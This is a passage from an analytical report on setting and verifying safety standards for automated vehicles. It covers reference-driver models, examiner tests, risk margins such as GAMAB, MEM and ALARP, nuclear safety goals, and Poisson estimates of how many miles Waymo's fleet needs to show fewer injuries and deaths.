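In one example, both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the leading one brakes hard. The simulated driver needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds for surprise to reach the threshold. Including the time for the foot movement, the following car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

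Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses the centre line. They then tested the same settings on a third situation, a car turning right into the driver's path without giving way. The human data for this situation came from a Canadian driving-simulator study with 26 first responses for each of two versions. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Both the model and the participants avoided most crashes in the easier version but often crashed in the harder one. This match is better evidence for the model than a close fit to the first two situations, because nobody had adjusted the model to produce it.

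All three situations involve one other vehicle, which doesn't react to the driver. Waymo says the model can also show how a competent driver stays out of conflicts, which would help with the inheritance problem. But the paper's comparisons with human data test only responses to conflicts that had already begun.

Matching human behaviour is also a different goal from representing a careful and competent driver. When the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle, most of the human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs. With ten times as many plans to choose from, it crashed in 52 per cent. When the researchers removed the uncertainty from its predictions, it avoided every crash in that situation, though they warn that without that uncertainty the model could crash if the oncoming car turned back. An authority therefore has to approve the settings as well as the model,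 because the settings determine which crashes count as preventable.

### Whether a developer can build its own yardstick

Waymo designed NIEON, co-wrote the Reference Driver paper and uses both models to assess its own vehicles. Four of that paper's seven authors work for the company. Even if they acted in good faith, they had to make many choices about thresholds and penalties, and a developer benefits when the simulated human drives a little worse.

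Waymo replies that it has opened the model to outside scrutiny. Nature Communications published the research, and the company has released the research code and is working with regulators and SAE to agree on how to use such models. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created the underlying theory, called it "a remarkable piece of work". Friston is well placed to judge the theory but hardly neutral about its value, and his praise doesn't settle whether the model is careful enough to set a legal standard.

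Open code is the more useful safeguard, since outsiders can change the settings and see which results depend on them. But the licence is for non-commercial use such as research and teaching, so a rival developer would probably need separate permission to use the code in an approval. Outsiders also can't run Waymo's ADS through the same conflicts, so they can check the model but not the ADS's results.

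Olleja and colleagues found that a model already in a UN regulation braked later than ordinary drivers, which shows how much an outside test can add. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Waymo researchers, cites those findings and acknowledges that existing reference models tend to cover a narrow range of situations. Waymo has an interest in pointing out the weaknesses of rival models, but it describes the general problem fairly. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by fixing the model's settings before the test, choosing the traffic conflicts itself and keeping some of them secret from the developer.

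### Examining the vehicle

The examiner's method starts from driving standards that authorities already apply to people. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency have produced a set of behavioural competencies adapted from the British examiners' framework. According to *Automated vehicles*, officials will first use these competencies to consider applications for commercial pilots and expect them to support full authorisation later.

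DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking* describes how examiners record faults under competency headings. The Chief Driving Examiner sets a uniform standard, and the agency trains examiners to apply it and checks their marking. This makes the method more consistent than a general instruction to drive carefully. An examiner can also assess how a vehicle approaches a crossing before anyone steps out, which NIEON can't be used to do.

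The weakness is that an examiner sees little driving. The British car test lasts 38 to 40 minutes, according to DVSA's *Car driving test*, which is about 13 miles at an average of 20 miles per hour. A system that crashed once every 1,000 miles would have a crash rate hundreds of times the human average in American police records, but it would complete those 13 miles without a crash about 99 times in 100.

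An examiner can learn more from a short test about a person than about software, because a person's skill at one junction is a fair guide to their skill at the next. Software can be excellent at one task and poor at another. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation, one competency at a time. The software made the correct decision at traffic lights in every case, but had failure rates of 46 per cent when another vehicle was merging into a roundabout and 56 per cent when another vehicle was turning left. Repeating each task dozens of times with small variations revealed weaknesses that a single drive could have missed.

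The same software passed the cut-in test even though it over-reacted in 81 per cent of cases. As with the fuzzy model, a test that measures only danger can reward excessive caution. A human examiner might have marked the software down. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises scenario tests for concentrating on avoiding collisions and proposes judging driving behaviour as a whole, before release and in service. Its description of a good driver includes qualities such as patience and discernment, which someone would have to turn into measures and limits before a vehicle could fail for lacking them.

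The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific standard for automated lane keeping. The standard would define a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to qualify for examiner training at CBR, the organisation that runs Dutch driving tests. This requires more skill than an ordinary licence and, unlike the phrase in the law, identifies people whom a researcher could find and observe.

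Britain's entry test for driving examiners suggests what such a standard can include. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes a drive of about 45 minutes on various types of road. For about five minutes, candidates explain aloud what they have noticed, which risks they are prioritising and how they plan to respond. An ADS developer could provide something similar by giving the examiner a record of what the system had detected and planned to do, so that the examiner could tell whether it had anticipated a hazard or avoided it by luck.

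Researchers could also improve the reference models by putting drivers who met the Dutch standard through the same simulated conflicts as the ADS. They could then base a model's parameters on people known to drive well. The drivers could choose their own approach speed, so the comparison would no longer have to use the ADS's.

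## Setting the margin and the absolute limit

Once a tester has a human baseline, someone must decide how much better than the baseline a system has to be, or how much worse it can be and still pass. The British and UN phrase "at least as safe as" seems to set this margin at zero, but no finite amount of data can show that two crash rates are equal. If a regulator asks for 95 per cent confidence that a fleet is better than human drivers, a fleet exactly as safe as they are will fail 95 per cent of the time. A regulator who wants such a fleet to pass has to specify how much extra risk to tolerate.

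### Three forms of margin

Let *a* be the fleet's true crash rate and *h* the human rate. The null hypothesis in each test is that the fleet isn't good enough, and the fleet passes only if its record makes that hypothesis implausible.

| Form of margin | Null hypothesis | What the fleet must show |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority, with a tolerance *d* | *a* ≥ *h* + *d* | *a* < *h* + *d* |
| Superiority | *a* ≥ *h* | *a* < *h* |
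| Superiority by a factor of two | *a* ≥ *h*/2 | *a* < *h*/2 |

Suppose a regulator knows that human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles and will tolerate 0.2 more. Three fleets each drive 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have 200 injury crashes. For each fleet, the regulator calculates the highest true crash rate compatible with its record at 95 per cent confidence and compares it with the three limits.

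| Fleet's crashes | Observed rate | Highest compatible rate | Non-inferiority (below 2.2) | Superiority (below 2) | Half the human rate (below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 1.90 | 2.14 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 150 | 1.50 | 1.72 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Non-inferiority, common in medical trials, is easy to misuse. A company whose fleet had 3 crashes in its first million miles could truthfully report no statistically significant difference from human drivers. But that record is compatible with a true rate of 7.75 crashes per million miles, nearly four times the human rate. The fleet would fail a non-inferiority test, which requires the company to rule out a rate above the tolerance.

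With a lot of data, the tolerance can let a fleet pass even when the record shows with 95 per cent confidence that it is more dangerous than human drivers. For example, a fleet with 2,100 crashes in a billion miles passes the same test, although human drivers would have had 2,000. By setting the tolerance, the regulator accepts the extra crashes in advance, and it should have a reason, such as giving blind people a way to travel alone.

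Engineers often choose a factor instead. PEGASUS (2019), a German research project on testing automated driving, put the risk on German motorways at one fatal accident per 614 million kilometres and aimed to halve it. The automotive standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, also allows a safety factor. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example of an emergency braking system, which must not brake for no reason more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If people have one such collision per million kilometres, a safety factor of 2 allows one unnecessary braking event per 2 million kilometres.

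The factor may be little more than a guess. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) studied whether redundant AI perception systems make automated cars easier to test. They assume that people expect robots to fail 10 to 100 times less often than humans, and acknowledge that they have no deeper ethical or scientific justification for this. They allot only a tenth to a half of the permitted risk to the perception software, because other parts of the car can fail too. The software's limit is therefore between a twentieth and a thousandth of the human rate. If the human rate is one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, the limit is one per 5 billion kilometres at the lenient end and one per 250 billion at the strict end.

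### Principles from older industries

An engineer can look at how other industries chose their limits before inventing a new one. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018), a blog post about safety-critical systems, recommends this and lists several established principles. Three of them appear in both the European railway standard EN 50126 and ISO 21448.

**GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good", sets a relative limit on a new system's risk, based on the risk of an equivalent existing system. "Globally" means the new system can be worse in one respect if it makes up for this elsewhere. Published definitions differ on whether matching the existing system is enough. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, say it is, while Op den Camp and de Gelder describe GAMAB as requiring the new system to do better.

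The choice of existing system matters more. Human driving is the obvious reference now, and Nolte and colleagues note that the UN's lane-keeping regulation and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles both use it. But once regulators have approved one driverless fleet, they could use it as the reference for the next. A new fleet might then have to match a safety record far better than that of any group of human drivers.

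**MEM**, or minimum endogenous mortality, gives an absolute limit. Death rates are lowest at about the age of 10, and EN 50126 allows any one technical system to add at most a twentieth of that minimum to a person's yearly risk. The share is this small because people are exposed to several technical systems at once. Using recent death rates, Junietz and colleagues put the limit at 2.5 deaths per million people per year. The 1980s rates in the standard give a limit about four times as high, so the limit becomes stricter as medicine and public health improve.

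Under **ALARP**, "as low as reasonably practicable", a risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below a lower limit doesn't have to be reduced further. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. EN 50126 doesn't give values for the limits, but Junietz and colleagues cite an engineering text that puts the upper one near the risk of dying on the road, about 1 in 10,000 per year, and the lower one near the risk of being struck by lightning, about 1 in 10 million.

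That rule needs a price for preventing a death. In 1980 a committee advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tentatively proposed $5 million per early death averted, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). At that price, a taxi operator would have to fit a backup sensor that cost $2 million a year and prevented one death every two years, because that is $4 million per death. If the sensor cost $3 million a year, the operator could refuse it on a simple cost-benefit comparison. Under ALARP the operator might still have to fit it, because $6 million per death is only slightly out of proportion to the benefit.

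A fleet that beats every human baseline can therefore still fail ALARP if its operator has left out a cheap improvement. That omission would not by itself make the fleet fail GAMAB or MEM.

### MEM as a rate per driving hour

MEM limits a person's risk per year, while a tester counts deaths per hour or per mile. Junietz and colleagues supply the travel assumptions needed to convert one into the other for an automated car on German motorways:

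1. The system may add 2.5 deaths per million users per year.
2. Each user travels 4,000 kilometres a year on motorways with the system on.
3. The average speed is 100 kilometres per hour, so each user spends 40 hours a year in the car.
4. Each car carries one person, and the user faces no other risk from automated driving.

The limit is then 0.0000025 / 40 = 0.0000000625 deaths per hour, or one death per 16 million hours. This is stricter than the European Commission's guidance figure of one per 10 million. Based on the paper's figures, human drivers on German motorways have about 1.5 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, or one per 6.6 million hours at the same speed. An automated car would have to be about 59 per cent safer than these drivers to meet MEM.

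The second assumption has the greatest effect. If someone rides for an hour every day, or 365 hours a year, the same yearly limit allows only one death per 146 million hours. A regulator who writes MEM into a permit as an hourly rate is therefore also setting an assumption about how much the typical passenger travels.

### Separate limits for users, bystanders and the country

People accept much more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Junietz and colleagues use this difference to set three limits for an automated car on motorways.

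Users benefit from automated cars, so they may face today's motorway risk plus the MEM allowance. The total is 2.15 deaths per billion kilometres, about 41 per cent above the human rate. This is in effect a non-inferiority margin with a stated justification. Other road users get no direct benefit, so new dangers from automation, such as software faults, may add at most 0.25 deaths per million of them per year. Because they meet more automated cars as the fleet grows, the limit per kilometre falls in proportion to the cars' share of traffic.

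For society as a whole, the researchers looked at how far Germany's yearly rate of fatal motorway accidents strayed from its trend between 2010 and 2016. The typical deviation, *s*, is 0.094 per billion kilometres, equivalent to about 23 accidents in 2016. If automated cars have a share *m* of the traffic and *h* is the predicted human rate, their limit is

*h* + *s* × (1 − *m*) / *m* − 3*s*.

The table applies the three rules with the human rate held at 1.5.

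| Automated share of traffic | Limit for users | Limit on new risks to others | Limit for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.15 | 2.08 | 4.26 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 0.63 | 2.06 |
| 25% | 2.15 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 2.15 | No other drivers remain | 1.22 |

Society's limit allows the cars to be almost three times as dangerous as human drivers at first, requires them to be as safe as human drivers once they make up a quarter of traffic, and ends about 19 per cent below the human rate. It starts leniently because a small fleet can't noticeably change the national total. But 23 extra fatal accidents a year matter to the people in them, even if the increase is too small to distinguish from the usual variation. The limit for bystanders partly guards against this, though it would need rewriting for city streets, where pedestrians and cyclists would remain even if every car drove itself.

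### How the NRC put a number on "no significant additional risk"

American nuclear regulators had the same problem as today's vehicle regulators. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. Nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until a government study supplied one in 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inquiry told the agency to explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be.

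The NRC published a proposal in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983 and adopted the final policy in August 1986. One of its two goals is that people near a nuclear plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The agency turned this into two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within 1 mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
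- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first objective allows 5 deaths per 10 million people per year. An industry group had proposed an individual limit of 1 in 100,000, which is 20 times as high.

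The NRC defended 0.1 per cent as low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about the plant. This is an argument about how neighbours would reasonably feel, and no calculation produced 0.1 per cent rather than 0.2 or 0.05. The agency also said that a plant above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily impose a significant risk. The number was a goal for judging the regulations and couldn't be the sole basis for licensing a plant.

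Much of the criticism concerned how to apply it. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which could hide a high risk close to the plant. If a plant endangered only the nearest 10,000 people out of a million, the average would be a hundredth of the risk those 10,000 faced. NRC staff recommended 10 miles, and the advisory committee agreed but wanted the agency to consider 1 mile. The committee also noted that the cancer objective doesn't account for how many people are affected, so a plant beside a city can pass as easily as one beside a village.

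The committee also complained that the policy gave too little guidance on uncertainty. Nobody can observe a risk of 5 in 10 million per year, so analysts estimate a plant's risk by modelling accidents that have mostly never happened. The NRC left sabotage out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. In 1987 the committee recommended supporting the health objectives with limits closer to what engineers can analyse, including less than one core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A regulator of automated driving could similarly support a limit on deaths with limits on missed pedestrians or hard braking.

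The 0.1 per cent doesn't transfer well to cars. A limit of 5 deaths per 10 million people would allow about 170 road deaths a year among 340 million Americans, compared with around 40,000 now. A nuclear plant adds a risk to its neighbours' lives, but an automated car mostly replaces a risk that people already face. A country that insisted on the nuclear figure would keep the more dangerous human drivers until automated cars met it. The NRC's method is more useful than its number. It stated a goal in words, chose which people and what kind of death the goal covered, published a fraction and tested it against past decisions for two years before adopting it.

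### How much safer people want automated cars to be

Researchers have tried to find the margin by surveying the public. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk. Some people judged human-driven vehicles and others self-driving ones. They plotted the share of people who accepted each risk against the logarithm of its frequency, then compared the frequencies at which the two kinds of vehicle were equally acceptable.

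To be as tolerable as human-driven vehicles, self-driving ones had to be four to five times as safe, which means 75 to 80 per cent less risk. About half the respondents wanted 99 per cent less risk than the current level. The survey therefore supports two very different margins, one for a risk that people will tolerate and one for a risk they hardly think about. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would meet the first margin if it were applied to injuries, but is far from meeting the second.

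People's opinion of their own driving helps explain these demands. Nees (2019) surveyed American drivers online for *Safer than the Average Human Driver (Who Is Less Safe than Me)?*. Most rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than their own driving before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one or allow such cars on public roads.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants in all. It attributes the public's very high safety demands partly to this self-rating and partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a computer's decisions even when they are better than a person's. Both biases proved hard to overcome.

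Suppose the average driver has 2 crashes per million miles and someone believes their own rate is 1. A car with a rate of 1.4 is 30 per cent safer than average, but this person will think it is 40 per cent more dangerous than driving themselves. If everyone reasons that way, nobody will buy a car that could prevent almost a third of crashes.

Some of these drivers are right, however. If nine drivers have 1 crash each over the same distance and a tenth has 11, the average is 2, and nine of the ten are better than average. A sober, cautious driver who refuses a car that is only slightly better than average may be making a sensible choice. This is a reason to tell buyers how the car compares with careful drivers as well as with all drivers.

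The surveys are better at predicting who will ride than at setting a legal minimum. A passenger who wants a car five times as safe can decline to get in, but pedestrians have no say in which cars are on the street. Answers to hypothetical questions may also change once people have used the service. Still, a regulator that sets the margin far below what people say they want should expect anger after the first deaths.

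### RAND's case for releasing cars early

A strict margin delays a system that could already be preventing deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017) of the RAND Corporation estimated how such a delay would affect road deaths in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared a policy of releasing automated cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their model multiplied miles driven by deaths per mile, separately for human drivers and automated cars. They ran it for hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly automated cars spread and how much they improved.

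Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of the futures examined, and in some it caused more than half a million additional deaths. The gain from not waiting came more from letting the technology start spreading and improving sooner than from the first cars, which were only slightly better than human drivers.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year. Under early release, automated cars that are 10 per cent safer do a tenth of the driving for five years. From the sixth year, automated cars are 75 per cent safer under either policy, but early release gives them a larger share of traffic.

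| Policy | Deaths prevented in years 1–5 | Automated share in years 6–15 | Deaths prevented in years 6–15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | 2,000 | 50% | 150,000 | 152,000 |
| Wait five years | 0 | 30% | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Release early, then lose public trust | 2,000 | 20% | 60,000 | 62,000 |

The last row contains the main objection. If a few widely reported deaths persuade people to avoid the cars or lead a government to ban them for years, early release can result in more deaths than it prevents. Junietz and colleagues agree with RAND that some early risk is worth accepting, but they warn that a fatal accident in the first days of public driving could be decisive because of the media response, even if it was pure bad luck. The surveys make such a reaction plausible, but they can't show how large it would be or how long it would last.

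The model also assumes that a regulator can recognise a car that is 10 per cent safer. Before release, the uncertainty in any prediction of the death rate is much larger than 10 per cent, so a car released on that basis could be worse than a human driver. Developers also may not need a large public fleet to improve their cars. If simulation and supervised testing would have made the cars 75 per cent safer by the same date, early release adds only the small benefit of the first few years and any head start in adoption.

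Aviation gives some support to RAND's side. Junietz and colleagues cite Airbus data in which each new generation of airliners began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, then had the lowest rate after five to ten years. Strict reporting of accidents and near misses helped the industry find and correct faults. The early figures are unreliable, though, because new types make few flights at first. If the normal rate is one fatal accident per 10 million flights, a single fatal crash in the first million makes a new type look ten times as dangerous. Unlike driverless taxis, airliners also had a trained crew supervising the automation.

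Junietz and colleagues would handle the uncertainty by limiting how many cars a manufacturer can sell at first, while investigators monitor the fleet's accidents and near misses. A regulator could combine this cap with two margins. A small fleet could start if the cars were predicted to be at least as safe as human drivers, and could grow only after its crash record showed they were safer by a factor published in advance. The cars could then start improving without waiting for proof that can only come from driving on public roads.

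## Calculating how much evidence rare harms require

If a regulator lets a small fleet grow once its crash record is good enough, it has to specify how many miles that record must cover. The number depends mostly on how rare the harm is and how much safer the fleet really is. A large driverless taxi service can now collect enough evidence about injuries in weeks or months, but it still needs years to collect enough about deaths.

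### The Poisson model

Suppose a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile and it drives *n* miles. It should have λ*n* deaths on average, but the actual number varies by luck. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. The chance of exactly *k* deaths is

e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

If a fleet averages 3 deaths, it has a 5 per cent chance of none, a 22 per cent chance of exactly 3, and an 18 per cent chance of 5 or more. Two fleets that drive equally well can therefore have very different records.

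The model assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that deaths are independent of one another. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, say these assumptions may suit a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions and are an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Fleets change their software and move into new cities, so testers have to check how well the approximation holds.

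### How far a fleet must drive without a death

The shortest possible test is one in which nobody dies. A fleet with rate λ has no deaths in *n* miles with probability e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, the tester needs that probability to be 5 per cent or less, which gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / λ.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.2, the distance would be 250 million miles.

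The required distance also depends on the confidence level. The RAND report mentions that carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles. At 99 per cent, it would be 422 million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) considers levels up to 99.99 per cent, which would require 845 million miles at the same death rate. It derives the rule from a binomial model, in which each unit of distance either has a fatal accident or doesn't. The result is almost identical because two fatal accidents rarely happen within one kilometre.

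"95 per cent confidence" means that if the fleet's rate were at or above the limit, a record this good would turn up at most 5 per cent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the fleet is safe. Calculating that chance also requires a judgement about the fleet's safety before the test began, as Zhao and colleagues explain.

If a test allows no deaths over 275 million miles, a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and even a fleet that is 80 per cent safer than human drivers has only a 55 per cent chance. The 275 million miles are therefore a minimum, and a regulator who relied on this test alone would reject many fleets that would save lives.

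The same formula shows that a perfect record may prove little. Waymo's safety page reports a 100 per cent reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in each of three cities. The table compares the evidence behind these results, using the page's mileage and human crash rates to the end of June 2026.

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | What zero crashes show with 95 per cent confidence |
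|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | A reduction of at least 70% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | A reduction of at least 16% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | No reduction; the true rate could be 58% above the human one |

Human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of covering the Atlanta miles without a serious crash. A criterion that set only a percentage reduction would treat all three cities alike.

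### RAND's three questions

The RAND report is famous for its very large numbers, which people often mix up because they measure different things. The table gives the miles needed for each type of harm at 95 per cent confidence. The injury and crash figures cover only reported cases, with rates of 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles.

| Question | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
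| How far must a fleet drive without any such event to show that its rate is no higher than the human one? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| How far must it drive to measure its own rate to within 20 per cent? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| How far must a fleet that is truly 20 per cent safer drive to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safer? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

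After *x* deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error on a fleet's estimated death rate is roughly 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many. The 1.09 figure is the human baseline, used here only as a guess at the fleet's own rate.

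Showing an improvement means ruling out the human rate. If the human rate is λ₀ and the fleet's true rate is λ₁, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent and the 0.842 sets the power at 80 per cent. Without the 0.842, the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer then has only an even chance of passing. The British Law Commissions' report gives 8.8 billion miles as the distance needed to show a 20 per cent improvement, but that figure is the answer to the question about precision.

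The required distance rises sharply as the gap between the two rates narrows. For a fleet only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, it is 215 billion miles, more than Americans drive in three weeks. Kalra and Paddock mention that a regulator might accept a fleet slightly worse than human drivers while expecting it to be better. If the regulator tolerated a death rate 10 per cent above the human one, the same formula would give about 5 billion miles for the fleet that is truly 20 per cent safer, less than half the original distance.

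In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach for every serious harm. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles, and RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. The fleet has already passed the 161 million miles in the injury column. At 4 million miles a week, 275 million would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

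### Why the size of the improvement matters most

RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for demonstrating a modest improvement in safety, and a much safer fleet needs far fewer. RAND's formula fails for large improvements, though, because it approximates the Poisson distribution with a bell curve. For a fleet that is 80 per cent safer, it gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

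An exact test avoids the problem. The tester chooses *c*, the largest number of deaths at which the fleet can still pass, then finds the expected number of deaths at which human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of having *c* or fewer. That number is 3.0 for *c* = 0, 4.7 for *c* = 1 and 6.3 for *c* = 2. The tester then calculates how likely a fleet with the hoped-for improvement is to have *c* or fewer deaths.

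For a fleet that is 80 per cent safer, the calculation runs as follows:

- With 3.0 expected human deaths, the fleet averages 0.6 and has none 55 per cent of the time.
- With 4.7, it averages 0.95 and has at most one 75 per cent of the time.
- With 6.3, it averages 1.26 and has at most two 87 per cent of the time.

The test therefore needs 6.3 expected human deaths to reach 80 per cent power. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that requires about 580 million miles. The next table repeats the calculation for other improvements.

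| True reduction in deaths | Expected human deaths needed | Miles needed | Most deaths with which the fleet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 141 | 12.9 billion | 121 |
| 50% | 19.4 | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 580 million | 2 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 440 million | 1 |

The exact figure for a 20 per cent improvement is somewhat higher than RAND's 11 billion miles, but the choice of method affects the result much less than the size of the improvement does. Showing a 20 per cent improvement takes 22 times as many miles as showing an 80 per cent one.

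If the law requires only that a fleet be safer than human drivers, a regulator can confirm this fairly soon for a fleet that reduces harm by 80 per cent, but may never be able to confirm it for deaths if the reduction is 20 per cent. Rejecting the second fleet because its improvement isn't statistically significant would treat a lack of evidence as evidence of danger. A regulator can avoid this by stating in advance the smallest improvement the test should detect, then checking whether the planned mileage is enough to detect it.

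### An exact interval for Waymo's serious injuries

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. The city figures imply that two were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Three is a small number, and the fleet could have had more or fewer by luck. To find the range of true averages compatible with 3 crashes, the tester solves two equations:

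1. The lower limit is the average at which a fleet would have 3 or more crashes only 2.5 per cent of the time. This is 0.6.
2. The upper limit is the average at which it would have 3 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. This is 8.8.

The exact 95 per cent interval for the average count runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both limits by the 58 expected crashes gives 1 and 15 per cent of the human rate, a reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent.

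This calculation treats the 58 as a fixed number, although it comes from human crash records, which also vary randomly. Waymo's method allows for that variation by using a binomial calculation of how the crashes divide between the fleet and the human drivers. Doing so here would lower the bottom of the interval only from 85 to 84 per cent, even if the human rate came from just 58 crashes over the same distance. Similarly, Waymo shows that its interval for airbag crashes hardly changes once the human drivers have covered more than 100 million miles.

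A late police report could change the result more. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the report, and lists it as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If two more crashes turned out to be serious, the fleet's total would rise to 5 and the interval would run from 80 to 97 per cent. Waymo's cars would still clearly have fewer serious crashes than the baseline predicts.

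### Why the same miles don't settle deaths

Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths on its safety page because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough in its cities to detect a statistically significant difference. The national death rate is a poor guide to how far it would need to drive, because fatal-crash rates differ so much between cities and types of road.

To see how much the local benchmark matters, suppose human drivers on an average city's surface streets are in 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The rate might be a third of that in a city as safe as Boston and three times that in one as dangerous as Memphis. The table applies each rate to Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

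| Human fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Expected over Waymo's distance | Most fatal crashes with which a fleet could show it is safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | Even none would be too many |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 12.2 | 6 |

At least two fatal crashes happened within that distance, according to news reports. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Another happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a second vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and fled.

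Two fatal crashes are compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. That range runs from 94 per cent fewer fatal crashes than the 4.1 expected of human drivers at the middle rate to 78 per cent more. Two crashes would demonstrate an improvement only if the local human rate were at least 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

A tester can't assume that deaths have fallen by the same 95 per cent as serious crashes overall. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so both fatal crashes should be among its 3 serious ones, which would leave only one that wasn't fatal. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly, especially as other drivers seem to have caused the deaths.

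A third death followed in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. The 271.3 million miles don't cover this crash because the data stop in June and exclude Dallas. A criterion based on involvement would still count it.

### New software and pooled versions

Under a strict reading of the Poisson model, the count would restart whenever the software changed, because the new version might have a different crash rate. Zhao and colleagues distinguish small updates, which may leave the overall rate almost unchanged, from major ones such as a new architecture or a thoroughly retrained component. They note that moving to a very different environment may also change the rate.

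Restarting the evidence count with each software version is more practical than it used to be. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) matched 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 with three software versions. It estimated that the cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities during that period, or about 39 million per version if the versions had equal shares. At Waymo's average human baseline, human drivers would have about 8 serious crashes over 39 million miles, which is enough to detect an 80 per cent reduction for each version separately. At RAND's rate, there would be only about 0.4 deaths over the same distance, so a count of deaths that restarted with each version would keep restarting before it could show a reduction.

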